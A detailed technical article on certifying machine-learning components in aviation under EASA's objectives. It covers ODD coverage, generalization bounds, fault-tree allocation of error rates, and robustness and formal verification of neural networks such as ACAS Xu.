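Suppose the sign detector reports a stop sign that isn't there when the sun is low, the pavement is wet and vibration blurs the picture. The low sun makes a red reflection on the wet pavement, and the blur turns the reflection into a shape the network takes for a sign. If any of the three conditions is absent, the detector works correctly. To keep the example small, give each parameter only two values:

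| Test | Sun | Pavement | Picture | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Sharp | Correct |
| 2 | High | Wet | Blurred | Correct |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Blurred | Correct |
| 4 | Low | Wet | Sharp | Correct |

These four tests cover every pair of values, so pairwise coverage is 100%. Wet pavement appears with a blurred picture in test 2, a low sun with a blurred picture in test 3, and a low sun with wet pavement in test 4. The detector passes every test, but no test combines all three conditions, so the fault goes undetected.

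The same can happen with ten parameters and four values each. The fault then occurs in 16,384 of the 1,048,576 combinations, or one in 64. If engineers tested 300 combinations chosen at random, all equally likely, they would miss the fault less than 1% of the time. Operational data are not so evenly spread. If each of the three conditions occurs in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, all three occur together in one picture in 8,000. A test set of 150 operational pictures would have about a 2% chance of including such a picture.

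A larger pairwise evaluation could catch this fault. Suppose the engineers have several hundred pictures with a low sun and wet pavement, spread evenly over the four levels of blur. If the detector fails at one level, its score for that pair drops by about a quarter, and someone will probably investigate. The engineers could also test all 7,680 combinations of three values. But an applicant can cover all the pairs without doing either.

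### Features that the ODD doesn't name

More thorough testing would eventually find the three-condition fault, because it depends on parameters in the ODD. A more serious objection is that images vary in ways no list of parameters captures. EASA acknowledges that it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images".

A network can learn from anything in its training pictures, including things nobody thought to list. Suppose every sign in the simulator stands on mown grass, and the detector learns to treat the edge of the grass as part of a sign. It then misses some signs at an airport where they stand on gravel. If the ODD has no parameter for the ground under a sign, engineers could fill all 1,048,576 boxes with pictures of signs on grass, and the detector would pass every test with complete coverage.

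Representative sampling is a partial answer because it doesn't require anyone to name the feature. If engineers collect real pictures from a fair sample of the airports where the detector will work, signs on gravel should appear about as often as in service. This is a good reason for EASA's preference for real test data. Sampling works poorly for rare features, though, and a sample from a few airports may miss a feature that is common elsewhere. Methods that work on whole pictures, such as distribution discriminators, don't need a list of features either, but Galibert and colleagues found that experts still have to interpret their results.

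Galibert and colleagues recommend using the trained model itself to improve the data. Engineers first use the ODD to specify what data to collect, then study the model's behavior to find biases and gaps in the dataset. If the detector misses signs on gravel during a trial, they can add ground surface to the ODD and collect more pictures. EASA allows for this by having applicants reassess the ODD under DM-08. The method improves the ODD over time, but someone must notice or suspect a failure before the detector enters service.

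Other researchers have tried to make the list more thorough. Werner's 2026 framework derives the constituent's ODD step by step from the system's operational domain (OD). In an earlier version, described in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), engineers go through each attribute of the OD and decide whether the constituent needs it. They then translate the attributes into what the constituent perceives, add task-specific concepts, and record the result in a table. A reviewer can therefore see why an attribute is missing, which is harder with a list that an expert wrote from memory.

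Werner applied the method to PYCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance system, and wrote separate ODDs for its vertical and horizontal parts. These ODDs were more detailed than others for the same use case. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) addresses the next step, which is to show that the evidence covers a written ODD. It tests its method on VerticalCAS, another collision-avoidance system.

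A more detailed ODD is harder to cover exhaustively. Adding an eleventh parameter with four values raises the number of pairs only from 720 to 880, but it raises the number of full combinations from about one million to more than four million. An applicant who tests only pairs would therefore cover a smaller share of the full combinations, even though the ODD describes the operating conditions better.

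Collision avoidance is also an easier case than sign detection. The ODD that MLEAP used for its collision-avoidance system has six parameters: the time until the aircraft lose separation, the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both. A network that receives only these six numbers can't respond to an image's background. Engineers can still leave out a parameter that matters. Werner's example of a similar system's advice also specifies the previous advisory, which is not among the six. An applicant who trains a separate network for each previous advisory can leave it out of the ODD, but it belongs there if the network receives it as an input.

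Engineers can also compare these networks' output with every entry in the data table they compress. Werner explains that the ACAS X collision-avoidance system relies on a large table of precalculated data, which engineers want to compress with neural networks because it is hard to store on certified aircraft computers. The compression loses some information, but researchers have proposed a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. A sign detector has no table to compare against, because nobody can list the correct answer for every possible picture.

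## Can an applicant bound a model's error on inputs it has not seen?

When nobody can list the correct answer for every input, an applicant has to predict a model's future errors from its past ones. EASA's objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and LM-14 requires the applicant to verify them on the test data. An applicant with a large, independent test set can meet both objectives for the model's average error. Bounds that depend on the model's complexity were too loose to be useful for the large networks that researchers tried for EASA. Neither kind of bound rules out rare errors, which ordinary testing is most likely to miss.

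### The gap, the tolerance and the probability

The *generalization gap* G is the difference between a model's error in operation, E_out, and the error engineers measured during development, E_in:

G = |E_out − E_in|

In EASA's formula, E_in is the error on the training data. If the airport sign detector gives a wrong answer for 2% of its training pictures and would do so for 5% of all the pictures it meets in service, the gap is 0.03. Nobody can calculate the gap exactly, because nobody has the future pictures. An applicant can only limit it with a statement about probability:

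P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The tolerance ε is the gap the applicant will accept, and the probability that the real gap is at least that large is less than δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the gap is below one percentage point with a probability of more than 95%.

The 95% refers to how often the bound would hold if the data were collected again, not how often the detector is right. If 100 teams each collected a new dataset in the same way, the bound would hold for about 95 or more of them, but no team could tell whether it held for theirs.

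LM-04 applies before training and LM-14 after it, when the applicant records evidence that the bound was valid. A loose bound passes this check easily, but an applicant who promises a gap below 0.5 and then finds one of 0.03 has learned almost nothing from the bound. EASA sets no general limit on ε, but applicants have a reason to keep it small because they must add the gap as a margin in the safety assessment. EASA expects both objectives to be harder to meet in unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels.

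### A bound from the training data

EASA's example comes from work that the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in 1971. It depends on the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points in all eight ways, as long as they aren't in a row, but it can't divide any four points in all 16 ways, so straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A very flexible family can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones, so a low training error is weaker evidence of low error on new inputs.

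With N training examples and a VC dimension of d, the bound is:

G < √( [d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N )

Take a VC dimension of one million, which is not extreme for a neural network, since the figure tends to grow with the number of weights. To bring the gap down to 0.01 with 95% probability, N has to satisfy:

N = 10,000 × [10^6 · ln(2N/10^6) + ln(20)]

N appears on both sides, so it is easiest to solve for it by trial. The two sides agree when N is about 124 billion training examples. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need about 130 years to collect that many, and people would then have to label them.

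| Training examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.55 |
| 100 million | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 |
| 10 billion | 0.031 |
| 124 billion | 0.010 |

Almost all of this data requirement comes from the model's flexibility. The term for confidence, ln(20), is about 3, while the other term in the brackets is about 12.4 million, so an applicant could demand near certainty and need hardly any more data. EASA mentions compressing the model as a way to get a stronger bound, and under the formula this reduces the data requirement proportionally. But even with a VC dimension of 10,000, the applicant would need 1.24 billion examples.

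The bound is so loose because it must hold for every model in the family, including the worst, and for every possible distribution of inputs. Real networks often perform much better on new data than such a bound guarantees.

### What EASA concluded from its work with Daedalean

EASA examined the problem with Daedalean, a Zurich developer of autonomous flight software, in a project called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its example. Citing the resulting report, EASA writes in the concept paper that for neural networks and other large models, the bounds tend to be too loose unless the applicant has far more training data than anyone could reasonably collect. EASA does not rule out that applicants will be able to rely on sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. For now, it points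 them to bounds obtained during testing that don't depend on the model's complexity.

The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes several ways to lose a performance guarantee after obtaining it. Converting the model for the aircraft's computer can change its behavior. The inputs in service may not come from the distribution that engineers identified during development, and the report calls a match between the two an essential prerequisite. Engineers can also invalidate the guarantee by evaluating several models on the same test set without careful controls.

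### A bound from the test data

Once engineers have frozen a model, they no longer have to worry about every other model the training could have produced. They have one function, and it is either right or wrong on each test picture. They can then use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. To show that the error in operation exceeds the test error by no more than ε, the applicant needs this many independent test samples:

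n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For the same gap of 0.01 and 95% confidence, n is 3.00 / 0.0002, or about 15,000 pictures. The VC bound requires about eight million times as many. This n does not depend on the size of the network. It limits only how much worse the model does in service than in the test, which is the direction that matters for safety. To limit the difference in both directions, as in EASA's definition of the gap, the applicant replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and needs about 18,400 pictures.

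If the sign detector's developers had measured its error rate on their 150 test pictures, and the pictures were independent, the result would have supported a tolerance of 0.10. If the detector was wrong on 3% of the test pictures, the applicant could not rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate of 13% in service.

If engineers test 100 finished models and keep the best, they need about 38,000 samples instead of 15,000, because one of the models may do well by luck and the bound has to cover all 100. Collecting that many samples is feasible, but the calculation assumes that the engineers had settled on all 100 models before they saw any test results.

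A bound derived from the test data also causes a problem under LM-14, because the applicant is supposed to verify the bound on that same data. Using a second test set would make the check meaningful.

### How many samples without a failure?

A tolerance of 0.01 is far too coarse for many aviation purposes, but with Hoeffding's inequality, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance ε requires 100 times as many samples. For very low failure rates, counting samples until the first failure takes fewer samples. A model that fails on a fraction p of its inputs has probability (1 − p)^n of passing n independent samples, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. An applicant whose model passes that many samples without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model's failure rate is below p.

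| Failure rate to rule out | Samples with no failure | Samples with one failure | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | 473 | 15,000 |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 15 billion |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.5 × 10^18 |

For catastrophic failure conditions, engineers conventionally aim for a probability below 10^-9 per flight hour. If each sample were an independent hour of flight, 1,000 airplanes would have to fly continuously for about 340 years without a failure to demonstrate this. A well-funded test program could demonstrate a rate of 10^-5, but only for a model that almost never fails. A detector that misses 5% of signs will probably fail within the first few dozen pictures. To use such a detector in a safety function, engineers have to build a system around it that tolerates its mistakes.

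### What MLEAP found when it calculated the bounds

EASA expected MLEAP, the project that tried out methods for checking datasets, to refine the anticipated means of compliance for LM-04 and LM-14 as well. EASA lists a budget of €1,457,400 for the project and a contract from May 3, 2022 to May 2, 2024. The partners were Airbus Protect, a risk management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, which makes software for checking the reliability of AI systems.

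The project's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), also covers generalization for the same three aviation uses. The targets were at most 10% wrong words for the speech network and 95% accuracy for the damage detector, which looks for dents and lightning damage. The collision-avoidance network had to reproduce the tables of ACAS Xu, a system for drones. Galibert and colleagues chose a range of bounds from the literature, tried them on a practice set of small pictures of clothing, and then applied them to the aviation networks. Several bounds required training records, such as the initial weights, that the team did not have for this exercise. That left four bounds the team could calculate for all three uses, both before and after training.

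| Use | Adjustable parameters | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Damage detection (dents) | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 to about 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |

The bounds for the collision-avoidance network are usable. According to Galibert and colleagues, they put its average prediction error over the whole domain below a few percent. They call the bounds for the two large networks vacuous, meaning too large to exclude any realistic result. A model that is always wrong has an error rate of 1, so a bound of 15 on the gap would exclude nothing. Training reduced the bounds considerably, in one case from about 1.6 million to 468, but they were still too large to be useful.

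The success with collision avoidance is less encouraging than it looks because it came with a small network and a huge amount of data from an existing table. Engineers can also check the network against the whole table, so they need a statistical bound least in this case. Nor does a small average error guarantee the right advice. The network predicts a cost for each possible maneuver, and the system picks the one with the lowest cost. Galibert and colleagues note that the costs can differ by as little as 1%, so slight errors can change the command.

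Galibert and colleagues estimate that a tight bound for the large networks would require more than a billion training samples. They attribute this to a gap in the theory, which can't yet explain why deep networks do as well as they do on unseen data. A vacuous bound is therefore not evidence that a network is bad. In their summary, they call the results for deep networks inconclusive.

The values in the table also don't count against bounds from an independent test set. The team did reject one bound based on validation data, by Kawaguchi and colleagues, because it took the number of candidate models to be infinite. An applicant who tests one frozen model, or a short list fixed in advance, avoids that problem. Galibert and colleagues themselves give a test-set formula, which requires 265 million samples for a tolerance of 0.0001 at 99% confidence. (A footnote puts the requirement for a tolerance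 of 0.01 at 90% confidence at almost 50,000 samples, but their formula gives about 15,000.)

The speech results show the weakness of LM-14 most clearly. Airbus's model got 11.43% of the words wrong on Airbus's test recordings, close to the target, but 91.05% wrong on ATCO2, a collection of recordings from elsewhere. Airbus had trained the model only on recordings from French airports, and many of the accents, airports and airlines in ATCO2 were new to it. Yet the anticipated bounds were valid on the test data, so the model formally satisfied LM-14. Galibert and colleagues conclude that a bound has to be tight before an applicant can use it to guarantee anything.

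They also looked briefly at *conformal prediction*, in which a model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The size of the set can indicate how uncertain the model is. They consider the method a useful supplement that needs more work before anyone can connect it to a guarantee of generalization. They recommend combining bounds with simulations, statistical comparisons of models and a close study of the errors.

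### Errors that fit inside a valid bound

Even a tight bound limits only the average error. An airport might supply one in 10,000 of the pictures the sign detector processes in service, and all of them might show a red billboard that the detector reports as a stop sign. The detector would be wrong every time for pilots who use that airport, but this would add only 0.0001 to its average error, a hundredth of the tolerance that 15,000 test pictures can support. A test set of that size has about a 22% chance of containing no picture from the airport, and one or two would hardly change the score. Galibert and colleagues note more generally that good average performance does not prevent a model from doing badly in some regions of its domain.

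An engineer who looks at the individual errors might still notice the billboard. Examining the errors on the test pictures can therefore provide better evidence about unintended behavior than the bound calculated from the same pictures.

The bound also assumes that the test samples and the operational inputs come from the same distribution, so it guarantees nothing if the applicant's data are unrepresentative. Airbus's speech model worked well on recordings like those in its training data, so more recordings from French airports would have tightened the bound without revealing the model's problem with other accents.

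Independence is the assumption that applicants are most likely to break, because cameras make it easy to collect many frames from the same run. At 30 frames a second, a little over eight minutes of video contains 15,000 frames. Treating those frames as independent would give a tolerance of 0.01, even if they all came from one taxi run, which can't show how a detector performs at every airport. The same number of frames could come from 100 separate runs of 150 frames each. If the detector is always either right throughout a run or wrong throughout it, the applicant has only 100 independent samples, and the tolerance is 0.12. In most data, frames from the same run will be partly dependent, and the applicant has to find out how much.

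### From a model's error rate to a system's failure rate

Conventional safety assessments assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. EASA departs from this for trained models. Where the safety requirements are quantitative, it wants the model's performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode will occur.

In the suggested approach, engineers list the ways the AI/ML constituent can fail and choose corresponding metrics. They convert the measured errors into probabilities, with the generalization gap as a margin, and work out how post-processing changes the result. They also study the inputs with unusually large errors. If these are concentrated in one part of the operational design domain (ODD), the engineers can restrict the system's use there or change its architecture. If the margin is too big to meet the safety requirement, they can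 constrain the training further or redesign the system.

EASA warns that these errors are averages and concedes that it is difficult to connect probability in machine learning with safety analysis. The list of failure modes is also limited to failures someone has thought of. Of these steps, the study of large errors is most likely to expose unintended behavior.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates allowed failure probabilities for a system that looks for No Entry signs during taxi and warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failure counts as minor, with an allowed probability of 10^-3 per flight hour. A *fault tree*, which shows how component failures combine into a system failure, gives the sign-detecting component an allowed probability of 4 × 10^-4 per flight. With an average of two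 signs per flight, this becomes 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation.

The component gets 12 pictures in which to find each sign, and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each picture with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is:

P = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

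Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. The probability of failure reaches the limit of 2 × 10^-4 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the probability of failure to about 5 × 10^-5. A network that misses one picture in ten could therefore support a system that misses about one sign in 20,000.

The difference between 0.124 and 0.1 leaves room for the generalization gap. Pai sets the tolerance to half of that difference, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality then requires at least 26,393 independent samples. Pai notes that this number is pessimistic, because the inequality has to hold for any distribution, and that other methods could need fewer samples. For example, a normal approximation at a miss rate of 0.1 needs about 6,800.

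The low failure probability depends on the 12 pictures being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they aren't, since they show the same scene moments apart. Suppose 1% of signs are faded, and the network misses 80% of the pictures of faded signs but only 9.3% of the others. Its average miss rate is still 10%, so it meets the requirement. But the component almost never confirms a faded sign, so its overall probability of failure is nearly 1%, about 50 times the limit.

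Pai answers that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated data. One requirement is that the component miss a sign in fewer than 2 × 10^-4 of taxi operations. The distinction is sound, but it brings back the burden of direct testing. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, an applicant would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure, even though the failure condition is classified only as minor.

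Pai's method covers yes-or-no detection and leaves models that predict a number to later work. Dalla Corte's master's thesis, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), proposes a certification process for those models. A more important restriction for unintended behavior is that Pai considers only scenes with a No Entry sign and assumes that nothing else in them could be mistaken for one. Pai plans to account for false detections later and says that the requirements are too optimistic without them. A network could meet all the current requirements and still report a No Entry sign at every red billboard.

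## Can an applicant show that a model is stable and robust?

A model's error rate doesn't show how suddenly its answer can change. The airport sign detector might recognize a stop sign in one picture and miss it in the next, even if the two differ only by a little sensor noise. EASA has separate objectives for such problems. For a small network with a handful of numerical inputs, engineers can sometimes prove that the effect of disturbances stays acceptable throughout the operational design domain (ODD). For networks that process images, the proofs cover only chosen pictures and slight variations of them. Either kind of network can pass these checks and still consistently do something nobody intended.

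### Disturbing the training, the inputs and the conditions

Under Objective LM-11, the applicant must analyze the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much the trained model changes when details of its training change. EASA says instability can come from replaced data points, added noise, labeling errors, random starting weights and the choice of settings. Engineers might train the sign detector ten times from different starting weights and compare the results. If only one of the ten networks labels red billboards as stop signs, that behavior depends on the starting weights, and the engineers know they need more pictures of billboards. If all ten make this mistake, the algorithm is stable, but comparing the networks won't reveal the mistake.

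LM-12 concerns the stability of the trained model. The applicant disturbs the inputs in ways likely to occur in service, such as adding sensor noise, and checks the output throughout the ODD, including edge cases. This could expose erratic behavior, such as a detector that misses a sign whenever a few pixels flicker. The applicant decides how large the disturbances are and how much the output may change, but EASA wants the disturbances to be representative of the ODD.

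The robustness tests under LM-13 include snow, fog and adversarial inputs. They could expose behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as a detector reporting signs in falling snow.

Other documents define stability and robustness differently. Galibert and colleagues note that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "robustness" for both regular and adverse inputs. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, associates stability with disturbances around training points and robustness with inputs near the boundary of the ODD. He treats failures of either as unintended behavior. An applicant who uses a published research result therefore has to check which of EASA's objectives it supports. A proof that covers every small change to a picture can help with both LM-12 and LM-13, since those changes include random noise and changes an attacker might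 choose.

### A proof with two inputs

A test shows what a network does with one input. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove something about every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has run. Take a very small network with the inputs x and y and this output:

ReLU(2x − y) − 0.5

ReLU, a function that many neural networks use, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a positive output from the network means "turn right" and a negative one means "turn left". At the point (1, 1), 2x − y is 1, so the network's output is 0.5 and the airplane turns right.

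If each input may be off by up to 0.1, 2x − y ranges from 0.7 (when x is 0.9 and y is 1.1) to 1.3 (when x is 1.1 and y is 0.9). The output therefore stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so these two calculations prove that the airplane turns right for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

If each input may be off by 0.3, the lowest value of 2x − y is 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1, and the output there is −0.4. The point (0.7, 1.3) is a *counterexample*, which anyone can confirm by running the network. The output first reaches zero when the disturbance is one sixth, or about 0.17. Whether this network passes depends on how accurate its sensors are, so an applicant who assumes too little noise can produce a correct proof that doesn't cover the errors the sensors actually make.

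### Why the proofs stay close to chosen points

The proof was easy because the network has only one ReLU. Consider a network with two:

ReLU(2x − y) − ReLU(2x − y − 0.5)

With a disturbance of 0.3 around the same point, the first term lies between 0.1 and 1.9 and the second between 0 and 1.4. A program that keeps only these ranges has to allow for the lowest first term occurring with the highest second term. It calculates that the output lies between −1.3 and 1.9, so it can't prove that the output is positive.

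In fact the output is always positive, because both terms depend on the same quantity. The program can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases. If 2x − y is at most 0.5, the second term is 0 and the output lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If 2x − y is greater than 0.5, the output is exactly 0.5.

Each ReLU that can switch between zero and a positive value may double the number of cases to check. A network for the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) cases. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by calculating tighter ranges and splitting into cases only where necessary, a strategy called *branch and bound*. When the disturbance is small, most ReLUs stay on one side of the switch, which leaves fewer cases. As the disturbance grows, more ReLUs can switch, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

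Engineers could try to cover the whole ODD with small neighborhoods and prove stability in each one. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and a neighborhood extends 0.1 in each direction, five neighborhoods cover one input. A network with five inputs then needs 5^5 = 3,125 proofs, which is manageable. The sign detector has 49,152 inputs, one for each color value in a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, so the number of proofs it needs has more than 34,000 digits. Its developers could prove stability around their 150 test pictures, but not for pictures outside those neighborhoods.

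### What a verifier found in a Boeing network

Cofer, who works at the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, worked with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev to analyze a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They used Marabou, a program that either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample. The network has eight inputs for distances, angles and relative speed, and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. It outputs a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second, left or right. It was trained by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 meters of another airplane. It had also flown in a controlled test with two real airplanes.

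The team checked whether the network's next turn brings the airplanes closer together when they are exactly 2,000 meters apart. Proving that the network never lets them get too close would have been better, but that requires following both airplanes over time, and no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind.

Suppose both airplanes fly at the same speed, and the intruder is on the right, heading 2 degrees further right than the network's airplane. If the network turns its airplane right by more than 2 degrees in the next second, the distance shrinks. The team considered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, because beyond that the limited turn rate determines the outcome whatever the network does. For every direction to the intruder they sampled between 0 and 180 degrees, Marabou found a case in which the network failed to keep its distance although it could have.

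The team then took five arbitrary inputs and checked how small a disturbance could reverse the turn. At one of them, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs switched the airplane from a strong left turn to a right turn. For an angle, that is 3.6 degrees, assuming that the scale from −1 to 1 covers the full circle. The team warned that the airplane might alternate between left and right turns. Any controller that has to choose between left and right must switch somewhere, so a reversal isn't necessarily a fault, but a reversal from a strong turn is harder to defend.

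Finally, the team wrote down what the network should do in six encounters, such as a head-on approach or an intruder overtaking from behind. The network met their expectations in only one. According to Cofer, the airplane always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. At the minimum distance, however, it does not turn away from an incoming intruder, and Cofer calls this "unintended behavior".

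The team suspected that the simulator had rarely produced these situations, so the network had little chance to learn from them. A counterexample does not show that an airplane would reach the dangerous state, because Marabou examined single moments and not whole flights. Marabou also accepts only linear constraints, so the team had to fix one of the angles in each analysis. The counterexamples are still valid, but the properties that held are proved only for the angles the team chose.

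### Formal methods on a bearing's remaining life

EASA investigated formal verification in a project with Collins Aerospace that produced the report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) in April 2023. The project used the example of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, which maintenance staff use on the ground. EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behavior under several of its objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

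*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers can verify a network of this type. The researchers wanted to prove that properties such as stability hold for all inputs, but existing tools could not do this efficiently, so they replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the points in the test data. They checked these by combining *abstract interpretation*, which calculates outer limits on the output much as in the two-input example, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

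The argument then depends on whether the test points represent the whole input space. Kirov and colleagues left to future work both the evidence that they do and mathematical limits on the error this assumption introduces. Their proofs are stronger than ordinary tests at the same points, but if the test data omit a type of wear, the proofs don't cover it either.

Collins Aerospace also turned the bearing example into a problem set for an annual competition between verification programs, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the company's description, which calls checks of correctness and robustness crucial for demonstrating "the absence of unintended functionalities". The set contains three networks with 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 adjustable parameters. Its properties are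 of three types:

- *Robustness*: the estimate must stay acceptable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity*: the estimate must respond in the right direction when readings shift steadily by 5% to 20%.
- *If-then*: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimated life must lie in an expected range.

The percentages make the robustness properties look broader than they are. Sixteen inputs are at most 4% of the total, but electrical noise could affect every reading at once. The if-then properties come closest to a check for unintended behavior because they limit what the network may output, not just how much its output may vary.

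### MLEAP's comparison of methods

The MLEAP project continued this work for EASA. Its team tried methods on open-source examples from the space, automotive and healthcare sectors as well as on its aviation uses. Galibert and colleagues compare statistical methods, which measure performance on test data, with formal methods and with empirical ones, such as field trials and expert judgment. These are some of their initial ratings:

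| Property | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable | Usable, with limited confidence |
| Robustness in corner cases | Suitable | Usable alongside statistical methods | Usable for very specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Whether the system can reach a given state | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |

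Training algorithms are probably too large for formal methods, so applicants have to rely on statistics for LM-11. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods to cover as much of the input space as possible. They found that engineers can mostly verify only local properties, although some models have few enough inputs for a global check. Numalis, a project partner, sells a tool based on abstract interpretation and so had a commercial interest in the question, but the team openly acknowledges that such tools are hard to scale up.

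The team concluded from its experiments that EASA's stability and robustness requirements are "indeed applicable". This means that engineers can carry out the checks and learn something from them, but a network that passes may still have unintended behavior.

### Are formal methods still limited to local evaluations?

In March 2024, EASA called formal methods a promising means of compliance for LM-13, but added that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". That is out of date for networks with few inputs and still broadly true for networks that process images. The problem sets in the 2025 competition show the range of what researchers attempt:

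| Problem set | Inputs | Adjustable parameters | What the programs try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety everywhere in a bounded space |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Ten properties in parts of the input space |
| Bearing life | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | Local and if-then properties |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same answer when each color value changes by up to 1/255 |
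| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | The same answer when between one pixel and all of them change |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. A program can analyze a network with 138 million parameters if only one pixel changes, but the vision transformer problems had to be limited to shallow networks with an accuracy of about 60%. These problems also exclude pictures that a basic method could already verify and ones for which an attack easily found a counterexample.

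Seven programs completed the competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs now use similar methods, running branch and bound on graphics processors. Verification of small networks has improved considerably. Early attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property.

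When a network has few input variables, engineers can also try to prove claims about its whole input space. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method that Collins Aerospace used on a neural network for an avionics function. Engineers divide the input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a proof fails, they obtain more data and divide the region further. If every region passes, the error is below the threshold for every input, including rare ones that a statistical bound on the average error could miss. The method requires a bounded input space with few dimensions and a source of correct answers for new inputs.

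Some of these techniques have reached commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* includes a worked example that uses an adaptive mesh to check the stability of all 45 ACAS Xu networks globally. A companion example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, runs the competition's winner within MathWorks' engineering software, starting with the first 2026 release. The networks choose between five pieces of advice, so there must be boundaries where a tiny change in the input switches the advice. Even a global check has to allow for these boundaries, and the applicant has to decide which switches are acceptable. An applicant might accept a switch from a weak left turn to a strong one, but not from left to right.

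Researchers can reduce the number of inputs to an image network by placing a second network in front of it. One competition problem involves a network that steers a taxiing airplane from camera pictures. Its designers attached a generator that creates a picture from the airplane's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, which makes it much easier to verify, but a proof then applies only to pictures the generator can create. If the generator never draws a red billboard, the proof doesn't cover how the network responds to one.

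Most competition problems also concern a single calculation, as in the Boeing study. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for systems in which a network's output changes its next input. For example, when an airplane turns, its angle to the intruder changes. Proofs for such systems would be better evidence of safe flight, but they require a mathematical model of both the airplane and the network.

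An applicant who relies on a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another program finds a counterexample. Under the strictest scoring, they counted five wrong or unsupported results from the runner-up, NeuralSAT, and none from α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked independently.

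### Behavior introduced after training

Even a correct proof about the trained model may not apply to the inference model that runs on the aircraft, because engineers often shrink a network by *pruning*, which removes connections, or *quantization*, which stores its numbers less precisely. Under LM-06, the applicant must document any such optimization that could affect behavior and assess its impact. IMP-04 extends this to every transformation after training, including a change of file format, and to the tools that perform it.

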